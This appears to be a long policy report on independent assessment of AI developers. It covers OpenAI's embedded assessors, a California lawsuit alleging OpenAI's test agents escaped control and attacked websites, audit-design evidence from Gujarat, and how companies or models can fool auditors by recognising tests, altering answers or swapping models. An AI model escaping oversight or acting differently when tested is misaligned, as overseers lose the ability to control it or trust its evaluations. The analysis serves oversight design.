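On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a longer arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors of OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. METR's July agreement had left out the effectiveness of safeguards. The protocols cover many of the same matters as a regulatory order, such as scope, disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with staff and publication.

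On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers think the pilot programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to include them. However, because the programme is voluntary, OpenAI can reduce the access further, as it has already offered less than it promised.

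### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on the day the company announced its new assessors. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* covers the questions that METR had agreed not to ask. It alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

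The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents.

If this account is right, the state got far less with subpoenas than METR got by agreement, at least about the one attack that METR examined. A likely reason is that METR could not sue OpenAI, while anything the company gave the attorney general, Rob Bonta, might become evidence against it. But METR's terms kept it from looking for a pattern, whereas the state's inquiry produced the figure of 80. That number is hard to interpret without details, because a loss of control could range from an agent opening a forbidden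 web page to another attack like the one in July. The lawsuit gives California a stronger tool, since a judge can order OpenAI to produce evidence and penalise it for refusing.

In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. The presence of the same problem at other labs does not settle whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and is a better argument for rules that cover all labs.

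California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the allegedly risky ones and repay money that others lost, Smalley reports. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also seeks an order to end the alleged public nuisance, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total at most $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted misleading statements to individual users.

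None of these three accounts of the complaint mentions a monitor. The state could ask for one later as part of an order to end the nuisance, as New Mexico did in its case against Meta. Judge Biedscheid refused that request mainly because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would check. California may find it easier to specify this because, according to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A monitor could test that directly by staging a harmless escape attempt and measuring how long OpenAI's staff took to notice and stop it.

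A coalition that includes the Iowa Attorney General has also demanded transparency from OpenAI about the attack, and it considers the company's products an imminent risk to residents of its members' states.

### Proposals to make outside assessment compulsory

In December 2025, before the attack, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They asked for third-party audits and suggested including academics and civil society groups among the auditors. The auditors would be able to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval, which METR could not do at OpenAI. The letter did not oblige any company to agree.

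Immediate publication could expose a weakness to attackers before the developer has fixed it. OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A fixed delay would address this risk without letting the company veto what the auditor eventually publishes.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a stronger law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorships on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Uthmeier has accused OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University. His proposal is the closest of the four to the orders against Meta and RealPage, because the monitor would be appointed after a particular harm. The monitor would probably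 need to read users' conversations with the chatbot, which raises a serious privacy problem. The law would also need to define "participate" carefully, since a chatbot might give a criminal the same information as a library book. If the company could choose the monitor, it would have an interest in choosing someone who read the word narrowly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would apply before any harm occurs. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier labs, and would let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a lab could see far more than outside testers of a finished model, but METR's experience suggests that their presence alone would not be enough. METR worked inside OpenAI for six days and still could not examine the company's safeguards,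 because OpenAI had not agreed to it. A law would need to settle who picks the evaluators and who writes their questions.

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. Sacks is right that large labs can absorb the cost of evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and Amodei runs a large lab. Congress could reduce the problem by applying the duty only above a high threshold of computing power or spending, which would exempt most smaller companies. The accusation does not count against using evaluators, particularly if the labs have no part in choosing them.

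A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the labs would have no say in choosing their evaluators. The news site Transformer describes the draft in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and has one Republican backer. Unlike METR, government evaluators would not need a lab's goodwill to get their next assignment. Hui Chen made a similar case for using civil servants as corporate monitors.

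The main practical difficulty is hiring. The evaluators would need to understand systems that the labs' own staff struggle to supervise, and the labs can offer such people much higher salaries. If many evaluators expected to work for a lab later, their independence would also be in doubt. Companies could reasonably object that people moving between rival labs would carry secrets with them. Anthropic feared that publishing METR's evidence would also reveal secrets. Even if Congress passed the bill, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, outside investigators without an order would still need the company's invitation.

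## Who assesses: qualifications, selection and payment

A regulatory order allows an assessment without the company's invitation, but someone still has to choose the assessor. The methods range from letting the company choose to having the authority appoint someone, and the company usually pays.

There is little direct evidence on which method produces the most truthful reports about AI systems. The best evidence comes from India, where economists changed the market for factory pollution audits and measured the results.

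### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat has required yearly outside audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

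*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how badly audits worked when the audited plants paid for them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

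The researchers and the regulator took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
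- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of readings for particulate matter (soot and dust) at these plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention. About 73% of them were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

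Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, which is good evidence that the incentives caused the improvement. Suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

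Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because a plant with a moderate violation faced little risk of a serious penalty, even if the auditor reported it honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

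The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it, and repeat checks would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the measurements. The evidence for paying auditors for accuracy is somewhat more direct, since reported pollution jumped just as those payments began, but something else could have changed at the same time.

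### What an AI order could copy

Central payment is the easiest feature to copy. The court or regulator could set a budget, have the company pay it into a separate account and pay the assessor from there, so that the company could not haggle over the invoice after an unwelcome finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for the AI industry to move away from direct payment by the audited company before the audit market grows much larger. The budget must also cover the tests in the work plan. Regulators should be wary of very low bids, because in Gujarat they often meant that the auditor had not taken the readings.

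An order could also require repeat checks. If an assessor tested a lending model with 2,000 invented applications, a second firm could rerun a random 400 and compare the results. The company would have to keep an exact copy of the model, since an update between the two tests could change the scores. Linking assessors' pay to accuracy is harder. It could work for measures that have a correct answer, such as an error rate or Meta's housing-ad figures, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether a privacy programme is "reasonably designed".

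The analogy is weakest for random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants, whereas an order usually covers one company, and very few firms can test an advanced AI model. After excluding firms that work for the company or its rivals, a regulator might have two or three candidates. A lottery among them would stop the company from choosing the most lenient, but all of them might still hope for consulting work from the same few developers. An agency with many orders, such as the FTC, could do better by keeping a vetted list and assigning assessors from it to all its orders, because a firm's next assignment would then depend less on pleasing any one company.

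A small market might help in one way, because a well-known firm has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that reputation is enough without oversight. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. AI developers are few and large, so their assessors could be at least as tempted to favour them.

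Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not prevent false reports, so rotating auditors seems a weak remedy on its own. Rotation would also be expensive for AI companies, because each new auditor would need a long time to learn their systems. For complex clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year at a time.

### The selection methods compared

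| Who chooses | Example | The company's influence |
|---|---|---|
| The company | X's yearly audits under the Digital Services Act | Can replace a critical auditor |
| The company, with the regulator's approval | Facebook's assessor; most skilled persons in British finance | Can propose only firms it expects to be lenient |
| Both sides together | Meta's auditor under the 2026 settlement | Can block a strict candidate |
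| Each side names members | Google's committee | Names one of five members and can object to two others |
| The authority | RealPage's monitor; experts under the AI Act | Can suggest names for RealPage's monitor, or object to an AI Act expert in writing |

Nobody has run an experiment comparing these five methods, and the Gujarat study tested none of the last four. But its results are strong evidence against letting the company choose alone. Approval by a regulator can screen out incompetent firms, but the approved firm still wants the company's next contract. PwC had the FTC's approval when it wrote its favourable reports on Facebook. Joint selection gives the authority a real veto, though it may favour candidates who have never offended anyone.

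When the authority appoints the assessor, the company loses its choice, as in Gujarat, but unlike with a random draw, the assessor may learn which conclusions please the regulator. A public search would help. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the American Bar Association's standards encourage the government to announce that it needs a monitor so that anyone interested can apply. The best arrangement for an AI order is probably an open call, after which the authority chooses the assessor with the court's approval and the company has a right to object to a specific conflict of interest.

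### What independence means

An assessor is independent if they have no stake in the conclusion and nobody with such a stake can reward or punish them for it. This applies to the regulator as well as the company. A fee that doesn't depend on the result only partly meets this test, because the assessor may still hope for another contract.

Many AI experts own shares in AI companies, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the audited company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees of a private company may find their shares hard to sell at short notice, and an index fund can give an auditor an indirect stake in a listed company.

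Rules in other fields also treat a client as a possible threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. For a firm with an income of $10 million, a $2 million assessment would exceed both thresholds. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few developers. That would make the rule easier to meet but permit more of the financial dependence it is meant to prevent. A full-term contract that the company can't cancel would deal with the problem more directly.

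Past and future jobs create similar ties. The bar association's standards rule out anyone who took part in the conduct at issue or worked on a related compliance programme that failed. Unrelated past work for the company counts against a candidate but doesn't disqualify them. These rules add to the one-year bar on ties with the company afterwards. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. The lead would sign the findings, to keep the role from being merely nominal.

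The order should also specify who can remove the assessor. Facebook's 2020 order requires a majority vote of the board's privacy committee for removal, which protects the assessor from managers but leaves the decision inside the company. The assessor is better protected if the decision belongs to a court that can dismiss them only for misconduct or incapacity. Short terms, like those Google proposed for its committee, weaken any such protection.

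Pressure on the assessor can also come from the regulator, as X alleged in its dispute over Ernst & Young. A regulator that chooses the assessor and controls the budget has much the same influence that a company normally has, which is a good reason for a court to hold the money and approve any dismissal.

### Grading independence on three dimensions

An assessor with none of these ties can still produce a weak check, particularly if it uses AI to do the work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on each of three dimensions. In the paper, "substrate" means the technical components a system depends on, such as its underlying model, tools, safety filters and hosting.

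| Grade | Parties | Shared substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed logs that reveal later changes |
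| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the assessor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI components, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records made in a protected environment that can prove which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. In the paper's example, an assessor appointed by a regulator gets a 3 for the parties. But if that assessor uses the company's own AI model to read the company's unverified logs, the other two grades are 0, so the overall grade is 0.

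METR's investigation at OpenAI is a less extreme case. METR took no fee, so it would score about 2 for the parties, but it relied on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, so it would probably score 0 or 1 for substrate. The investigators' own checks partly make up for this, because a person who repeats a check by hand doesn't share the model's components.

The reason for worrying about shared models is statistical. Suppose the company's system and the assessor's AI each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss a given fault is then:

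p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. With perfect correlation the figure is 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help much either. A group of *n* equally correlated reviewers is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. Those judges were rating AI output, so the figure may not hold for audits.

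The grades are rough. The paper's estimates of how many faults each kind of audit would catch come from assumed values that nobody has yet measured on real audits. Even within that model, the overall grade can mislead. An in-house team with a 1 for the parties and 3s for the rest would catch about 52% of faults in the worst case, while an audit with three 2s would catch about 46% despite its higher overall grade. The paper therefore calls for auditors to publish all three numbers.

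A regulator could still use the proposal as a checklist when drafting an order. Most of the orders cover only the parties, and even on that item RealPage's monitor scores below 3 because RealPage pays it. An order could require the assessor to disclose which AI tools it uses and to repeat the most important checks by hand or with a different developer's model.

### The skills an assessor needs

The skills an assessment team needs depend on what the order covers. To assess a model, the team needs people who can design tests, analyse the statistics and, if the team has access to the model's internal workings, interpret what they find there. Some risks also need specialists, such as a biologist to judge whether a chatbot's answers would help someone make a biological weapon.

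A deployed product includes much more than the model. An auditor of Meta's protections for teenagers has to understand the age-estimation model, the notification system, the usage records and how teenagers get around the controls. RealPage's monitor needs software engineers who can trace data and people who know how landlords set rents.

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its work. Assessing one takes an auditor's skills, such as sampling records and checking whether staff follow written procedures. Accounting firms have many people who can do this but fewer who can judge whether a safety test measured the right thing. A small AI laboratory may have people who can judge the test but too few with auditing skills.

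Few firms have all these skills, and keeping rare specialists on staff for occasional assignments is expensive. Brundage and colleagues recommend either a lead auditor who hires specialist subcontractors and takes responsibility for the whole result, or a consortium of firms. The lead should also see the results of any separate security tests, so that no risk is left out of both contracts. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also favours mixed teams for cases about social media and chatbots. It cites the monitors of US police departments, whose teams can combine experts in policing, community relations and data analysis.

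Formal qualifications exist mainly for those who audit management systems. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006:2025, a standard for the firms that certify companies' AI management systems against an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and covers conflicts of interest, the general and specialised technical competence of staff, proof of their knowledge and experience, outside experts and outsourcing. A mandatory annex covers how long an audit should take, which could discourage the kind of cut-price audit that plants bought in Gujarat. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because this is a new market.

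An order could use the standard to screen firms that will assess a company's procedures. Meeting it doesn't prove that a firm can test a model, since a company can have a well-run management system and an inaccurate model. Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that the standard covers impartiality but not shared AI components or whether someone could have altered the evidence.

### Cost, delay and expanding remits

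Companies object that outside assessors are expensive, and British skilled-person reviews do cost £2.5 million on average. It is harder to establish whether the money is well spent. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they counted only equipment in the costs of cleaner production, and the estimate does not cover AI. Chapman and colleagues, who support monitors, acknowledge that police monitoring has had uneven results and that it is unclear whether the cost always leads to the desired outcome. A large AI company can usually afford an assessor, but a budget cap or a narrower assessment makes sense for a small one.

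Delay is a stronger objection when a company needs the assessor's permission to release a product, because users could remain at risk while a safety fix awaits approval. An order can avoid most of this problem by requiring prior approval only for changes that could cause serious harm. The authority can also attach a standard contract to the order. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms mainly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, but such terms could also avoid months of negotiation like those that delayed Google's committee.

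The complaint that monitors widen their own remit deserves the most attention, because a monitor who charges by the hour earns more by finding more to examine. A fixed budget reduces that incentive but also rewards doing less work, so it needs to be combined with repeat checks like those in Gujarat. Under the bar association's standards, the order should also clearly define the monitor's responsibilities and authority.

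A very strict limit, however, could let a company satisfy a narrow review while leaving a serious risk unexamined, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust their scope as they learn more. The order could let the assessor investigate anything that bears on an existing requirement, but allow only the court or regulator to add new requirements. An auditor who found that Meta's age model failed for users of one language could then investigate the cause without asking permission, but could not start reviewing Meta's advertising prices.

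## With what access: model, data, computing power and people

Orders commonly give an assessor whatever information the job reasonably requires, so assessors and companies argue about what that includes. Assessors often want access to the model's internals, and companies often object. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much this access helps in three kinds of audit, and whether more queries or more computing power could replace it.

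### Experiments with an artificial auditor

The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, in place of a human auditor. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had, which was their measure of computing power. They trained each probe on cases with known answers, tested it on new ones, and ran every combination 64 times. If two combinations score equally well, an auditor could swap one for the other.

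At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the numerical score behind the answer. Higher levels gave access to the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the computation, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) with gaps of different sizes, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access cut it by only 1 to 3.

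A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average outputs for two groups, and the main difficulty in measuring it is sampling enough outputs. If a lender approves about half of each group, a gap measured on 50 test applications per group has a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points. With 5,000 per group, the margin is about 2 points. An assessor of a lending model should therefore probably negotiate a high query limit before asking for access to the model's hidden layers.

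The second task was to detect manipulated answers, using 1,500 small classifiers. The simulated developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to give the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

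A probe given only final answers scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, access to the numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The average with full access was therefore only about 0.69, partly because it includes probes trained on a single query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

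The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to tell whether a reply was a lie. The transcripts came from an existing dataset in which hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. These are the average AUROC scores for the largest probe:

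| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Using 100 transcripts and one hidden layer gave slightly better results than using 3,000 transcripts alone. Adding the other five layers improved the results little, as did using a probe 25 times larger. For Mistral's model, however, 3,000 transcripts alone gave better results than 100 with one hidden layer. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

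The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a model changed its usual multiple-choice answer because the user had mentioned a harmful purpose, and the probes for two of the three models tested did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the results on new kinds of lies worse, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of one kind. An assessor with access to a hidden layer also needs examples of many kinds of lies.

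### When one resource can replace another

An assessor can replace one resource with another if both help extract the same information. A fairness gap is visible in the outputs, so more queries and better analysis can make up for not seeing inside the model. A bare yes or no doesn't reveal which input produced it, so no realistic number of such answers will expose the swap in the second task. Lie detection falls between these two cases, because the text of a reply contains some clues and the hidden layers contain more.

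An assessor with a copy of the model's weights could also run as many tests as its computers allow, without a query limit. Goyal and colleagues did not test this or vary access to training data.

A regulator could not safely write the exact exchange rates into an order. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers, with five inputs each, and data the researchers generated themselves. The third used large models but only one audit question and a ready-made dataset. The auditors were simulated, whereas a person can choose the next question in light of the last answer, and another method might do better with the same resources. On the other hand, the probes for the small classifiers learned from more than a thousand models with known answers, which no assessor of a single company will have.

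### Answers meant only for the auditor

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study companies that change their answers to a regulator without changing them for anyone else. The manipulation could work like this:

1. The company learns that an audit is coming, often because the auditor has to give notice.
2. It recognises the test cases, for example because they arrive together or through a special account.
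3. It runs them through its real model and sees that it would fail.
4. It changes just enough answers to pass and sends those to the auditor.
5. Its customers keep getting the old answers.

The company may not have to change much. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the minimum for a fairness test:

Changed answers ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × number of test cases in the smaller group

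In a test with 200 people from each of two groups, a company can pass by changing two answers if the gap between the groups is one percentage point over the limit. If the gap is ten points over, it needs to change 20. But if the smaller group has only 40 of the 400 people, changing four answers in that group is enough to hide a gap ten points over the limit.

A company can also behave honestly during the test and replace the model afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much a new model could differ from the old one while matching it on every case the auditor tested. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and its audited model approves half of each. Even if the auditor picks the 400 most useful cases, the company could switch to a model that matches on all 400 but has a gap of 60 percentage points between the groups' approval rates.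 With 900 cases, the gap could still be ten points. This is a worst case. Few lenders would want such a model, and the gaps in the paper's experiments were smaller than the theoretical maximum.

A Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025) describes a related tactic outside a formal audit. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public Ad Library to check how well the company was handling scam ads. According to internal documents, Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. One stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta replied that this was not misleading because it had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did benefit users, but they also made the regulators' searches a poor guide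 to how common scams were elsewhere on the platforms.

An AI system can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use without anyone intending to deceive. According to Godinot and colleagues, Facebook changed its recommendation algorithm during a 2020 study of political polarisation without telling the researchers. A language model may also behave differently because it detects a test, even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

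### Ways to expose manipulation

An assessor can plant questions to which it already knows the answers. It might get them by using the company's public service as an ordinary customer. If the company can't tell which questions these are, the chance of catching it is:

1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*

Here *m* is the number of answers the company changes, *n* is the total number of questions and *k* is the number the assessor planted. With 50 planted questions among 400, the assessor has a 92% chance of catching a company that changes 20 answers, but only a 22% chance if it changes two. The planted questions must stay secret because, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove, a company that knows what the assessor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

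The assessor can also hide the whole test from the company. In the method that Godinot and colleagues propose, the company answers a large set of questions, perhaps 2,000, and commits to its answers cryptographically so that it can't change them later. The assessor then retrieves 400 answers without the company learning which ones. Retrieving each answer takes a fraction of a second unless the set is very large. In the researchers' calculations, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation, but the chance stayed very low when the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases. The real gain may be smaller, because the researchers assumed that the company would change enough answers to be fairly sure of passing, and a company willing to run a higher risk of failing could change fewer.

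Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts avoid much of this difficulty. They are easy to run on a public chatbot but harder on a lending model, because the assessor would have to submit invented applications to a real lender, and the order would need to permit that.

The assessor can also use production logs, which record what the system told real customers, to check its past behavior. The assessor draws logged cases at random, runs the same inputs through the model the company showed it and compares the answers. A mismatch means the model, its settings or the log differs from what the company described. Because the company keeps the logs, the order should require a format that reveals any later changes to them.

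Language models often give different replies to the same question, so an assessor can't show that a service has substituted another model just by finding a mismatch. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, offers a statistical test for such substitutions. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for ordinary differences in settings and counts the replies that still look out of place. The test needs the claimed model's weights but only text from the live service. The company tried it with 200 requests, a tenth of which a different model had answered. The test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged services that used only the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

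In one setting, the substitute was an older version of the claimed model, and the test never detected it. This is a serious weakness for checking compliance, because a company that wanted to cheat would probably substitute another version of its own model.

Access to a model's hidden layers helps because it is harder for a company to fake a consistent set of internal values than to change a yes to a no. However, the hidden layers show only how the model being assessed produced its answer, and the company might be serving a different model to customers. The strongest check is therefore probably a fixed copy of the model together with a sample of real outputs that the assessor collects itself.

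### What a model cannot show

Even full access to a model leaves out much of what an order may cover. RealPage's monitor, for example, could not reliably tell from a finished model whether the training data was old enough, and would need the data and records of its origin.

Training data can also help an assessor understand a model's behaviour. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team with only API access did not. This suggests that the extra access matters, but it doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed.

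Some evidence concerns the company more than the model. Internal test results can show what the company knew before a release, and incident records show how often a safeguard failed in use. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see governance records and how a company allocates its computing power, which could show, for instance, whether a promised safety team ever got enough of it to run its tests.

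An order can't give an assessor access to records that don't exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. Regulators should therefore specify in the order which records the company must start keeping, as Massachusetts did when it required Earnest to keep an inventory of its lending models.

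Employees can fill some of the gaps because they know about tests the company abandoned and incidents it never logged. They are more likely to mention these if they can speak without a manager or company lawyer present, and if the order bans retaliation, as Meta's 2026 settlement with the states does. An interview is only one person's account, so the assessor should use it to find records or design tests where possible.

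### Objections and what the answers cost

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders with only ordinary API access can work out features of a model, extract some of its training data or train a competing model on its answers. The usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information on such terms with financial auditors and potential buyers. The agreement limits what the assessor can publish and may stop the assessor from asking an outside specialist about a strange result. Negotiating it also takes time, as Google's committee found when it needed a separate agreement to see source code.

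Security is a stronger objection when the assessor asks for a model's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. A secure room with no internet connection would reduce the risk further. But the assessor might then have to leave its own tools outside and run its tests on machines the company can watch, which makes the tests easier to manipulate. The order could forbid the company from recording the tests, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

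Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The assessor would then be unable to check the summary against the original for mistakes like those in METR's AI analysis at OpenAI.

Sharing logs raises a privacy problem because they contain users' conversations, loan applications or locations. The company can remove names and addresses first, but that may also remove evidence the assessor needs. Meta, for example, estimated users' race from their surnames and ZIP codes, so an assessor without those details could not have repeated the estimate. It would be better to let the assessor analyse the full records on site and take away only the totals. The assessor would then have to save its code and ask the company to preserve the data so that others could check the work later.

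Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, is the hardest objection to overcome. An order can at least require the company to list each document it withholds, with the date, author and general subject, as American courts commonly expect in lawsuits. The assessor then knows which studies to repeat from the underlying data, although this duplicates work.

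A redaction log applies the same idea to the published report. It lists the reason for each deletion and who asked for it, and the assessor can add whether the deletion affects a conclusion. METR gave readers a general statement of this kind about OpenAI's redactions. The log takes time to prepare, and the company may dispute the entries as well as the deletions, but it is less work than the other measures.

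### The least access for common questions

The table applies only if the company answers honestly. If it might not, the assessor also needs unannounced tests or its own sample of real outputs. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support the rows on test cases and lies. The other rows follow from what each kind of evidence contains.

| Question in an order | Least access that can answer it | What the assessor could miss with less |
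|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat similar test cases differently by group? | Final answers to enough test cases, often thousands | Small gaps that look like chance |
| Has the system harmed one group of real people more than another? | Records of real decisions, with each person's group or an estimate of it | Effects of who applies and how staff use the system |
| Do customers get the model that the assessor tested? | A fixed copy of the model and a sample of real outputs | A switch to another model after the test |
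| Does the software use forbidden data when it runs? | Source code and the live data connections | An input that the company's documents omit |
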